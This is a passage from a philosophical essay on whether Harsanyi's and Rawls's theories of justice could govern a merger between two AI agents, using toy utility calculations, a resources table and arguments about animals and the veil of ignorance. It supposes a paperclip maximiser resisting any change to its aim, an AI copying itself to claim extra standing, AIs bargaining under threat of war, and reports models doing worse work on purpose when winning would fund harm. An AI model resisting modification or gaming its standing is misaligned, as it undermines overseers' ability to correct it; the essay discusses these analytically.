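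√(1 − x) − 0.25x.

If the successor weights all of this equally, A's share falls from 75% to 56%. B gains 19 percentage points by being spiteful. Harsanyi would remove the last term, which would restore A's share to 75%.

But B might refuse to sign that contract. If each agent has an even chance of winning everything in a war that wastes nothing, B's expected utility from fighting is 0.375, counting its spite. With A at 75%, B's utility from the merger is only 0.31. If the contract counts B's spite, A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.53, so both would rather merge than fight. Harsanyi's exclusion of spite is a reasonable rule for a moral judge, but here it could lead to the war that the merger was meant to prevent.

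Excluding antisocial preferences is also harder with machines. We can usually distinguish a person's malice from the rest of what they want. But an AI might have been built only to minimise the number of paperclips, perhaps by someone worried about paperclip maximisers. It would work against a paperclip maximiser as hard as any enemy could, but without ill will. If we excluded its goal as antisocial, it would have no preferences left to count. A rule that excluded only goals arising from hostile feelings would never exclude those of an AI without feelings, however harmful they were.

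### Rawls's persons and their circumstances

Rawls's theory has different requirements. The parties in the original position represent persons with two moral capacities, one for a conception of the good and one for a sense of justice. Rawls also followed David Hume in assuming that resources are moderately scarce and that people are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest. These conditions make justice both possible and necessary.

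A has a conception of the good in the minimal sense that it has an aim and can plan how to achieve it. But in his later work, Rawls required persons to be able to revise their aims as well as pursue them. A paperclip maximiser would resist any change to its aim, because it would expect to make fewer paperclips if it came to want something else.

A pure maximiser has no sense of justice, but AIs with moral training may have one. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. Those texts won only about 40% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. The models' apparent aversion to harm therefore affected their work, although their other preferences didn't. That falls short of a sense of justice, which would have to hold even when it put the AI at a disadvantage. Wasson and colleagues also found that an AI's judgment about which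 of two wrongs is worse can depend on the order in which it reads them, so its rivals would be unwise to rely on that judgment.

Rawls's condition of moderate scarcity is that there is too little for everyone to have all they want, but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A and B meet this condition because both do better by merging than by fighting. However, growth could eventually ease human disagreements over resources, while a paperclip maximiser would never have enough. An agent that needs only a small amount, such as one that wants to preserve a single archive, would be much easier to accommodate.

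Whether the condition of rough equality holds depends entirely on who the agents are. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war, it can't be sure of dominating B, but with a 99% chance it nearly can. In the 99% case, both agents prefer a merger to a war only if A gets between 99% and 99.99% of the resources. Hume imagined rational creatures so much weaker than us that they could never resist, and thought we should treat them gently but wouldn't owe them justice. A weak AI facing a strong one would be in the same position, except that the strong one might not be inclined to be gentle.

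An agent that can copy itself also makes it unclear how many parties to count, because it could claim a separate place behind the veil for each copy.

### Animals in the original position

Philosophers have argued over whether the original position can include beings that aren't human. Rawls held that we owe strict justice to those capable of a sense of justice, which seemed to him to leave out animals. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he didn't think a theory of justice had to explain why.

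The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer objected in 1979, in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position*, that Rawls's veil of ignorance isn't impartial enough. If the veil should hide the parties' race and sex, it should arguably hide their species too. Parties who knew only that they would be sentient creatures of some kind would want protection for animals, in case they turned out to be animals.

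Mark Rowlands developed a similar argument in the 1990s. Rawls hides talents and social class from the parties because nobody deserves to be born with them. Rowlands argued that the veil should also hide whether one is born rational, since that is equally undeserved. The parties have to be rational while they are choosing, but the beings they represent needn't be. Rowlands also argued that rough equality of power matters only if a contract gets its authority from a real bargain. If the original position is just a way of thinking impartially, it can include beings too weak to bargain.

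That is a good answer to Hume, and it would help a weak AI as much as an animal. But perhaps nothing can be good or bad for A and B, even though they could understand an agreement and might keep it if they had reason to. A pig can suffer but can't understand an agreement. Rawls left out animals because they lack moral capacities, and an AI might one day have those capacities without having feelings. VanDeVeer's veil would leave out such an AI, though it would include the pig.

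We could try to extend Rowlands's argument to consciousness, since nobody deserves to be conscious either. The veil would then have to hide from the parties whether they would be conscious. A trustee can choose on behalf of someone who can't reason, because that person still has interests to protect. It is less clear what a trustee should protect for a being to which nothing matters. The trustee could protect its goal, but that assumes goals count even when they don't serve anyone's welfare.

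Iason Gabriel avoids these difficulties in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by putting only humans behind the veil. Gabriel considers which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Like a constitution, the AI doesn't have to be a person for this to work.

The same approach could work for a merger if A and B act on behalf of people. For example, two countries might each have an AI, and their citizens could consider from behind a veil how a joint successor should treat them. Rawls's assumptions about persons would then apply to the citizens. The AIs would represent what the citizens want, but they may not do so reliably. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for numerical estimates of people's preferences, such as how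 much someone would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers.

### Energy, matter and computing power as primary goods

Rawls compares people's means instead of their satisfaction, and this looks like the easiest part of his theory to apply to machines. We can measure energy, matter and computing power without knowing what A and B feel, or whether they feel anything. Some primary goods, such as the social bases of self-respect, have no obvious counterpart for a paperclip maximiser. But resources would be useful even to an AI that only wanted to leave a moon untouched, because it would need them to keep others off it.

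However, equal resources can satisfy one goal much more than another. Suppose A makes paperclips, and its utility is again the share of available energy it receives. B's only goal is now to send a probe to a distant galaxy, which takes 60% of the energy. B's utility is 1 if the probe can leave and 0 otherwise.

| Arrangement | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half the energy | 0.50 | 0 |
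| B gets 60% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 62.5% chance that B gets 60%, otherwise A gets everything | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Applied to energy, the difference principle favours the even split, because giving B 60% would reduce the smaller share to 40%. But a half share is useless to B. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to Rawls in 1979, pointing out that a person with a disability may need more income than others to live equally well.

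Rawls's reply that people can adjust their aims is reasonable for people who have developed expensive tastes, but not for people with disabilities. It also fails for B, which can't choose to want a nearer galaxy.

The lottery in the last row is better for both agents than the even split, but B is worse off by Rawls's measure because its expected share of the energy is only 37.5% instead of half. Two AIs that cared only about their goals would choose the lottery and see no reason to compare their shares of energy.
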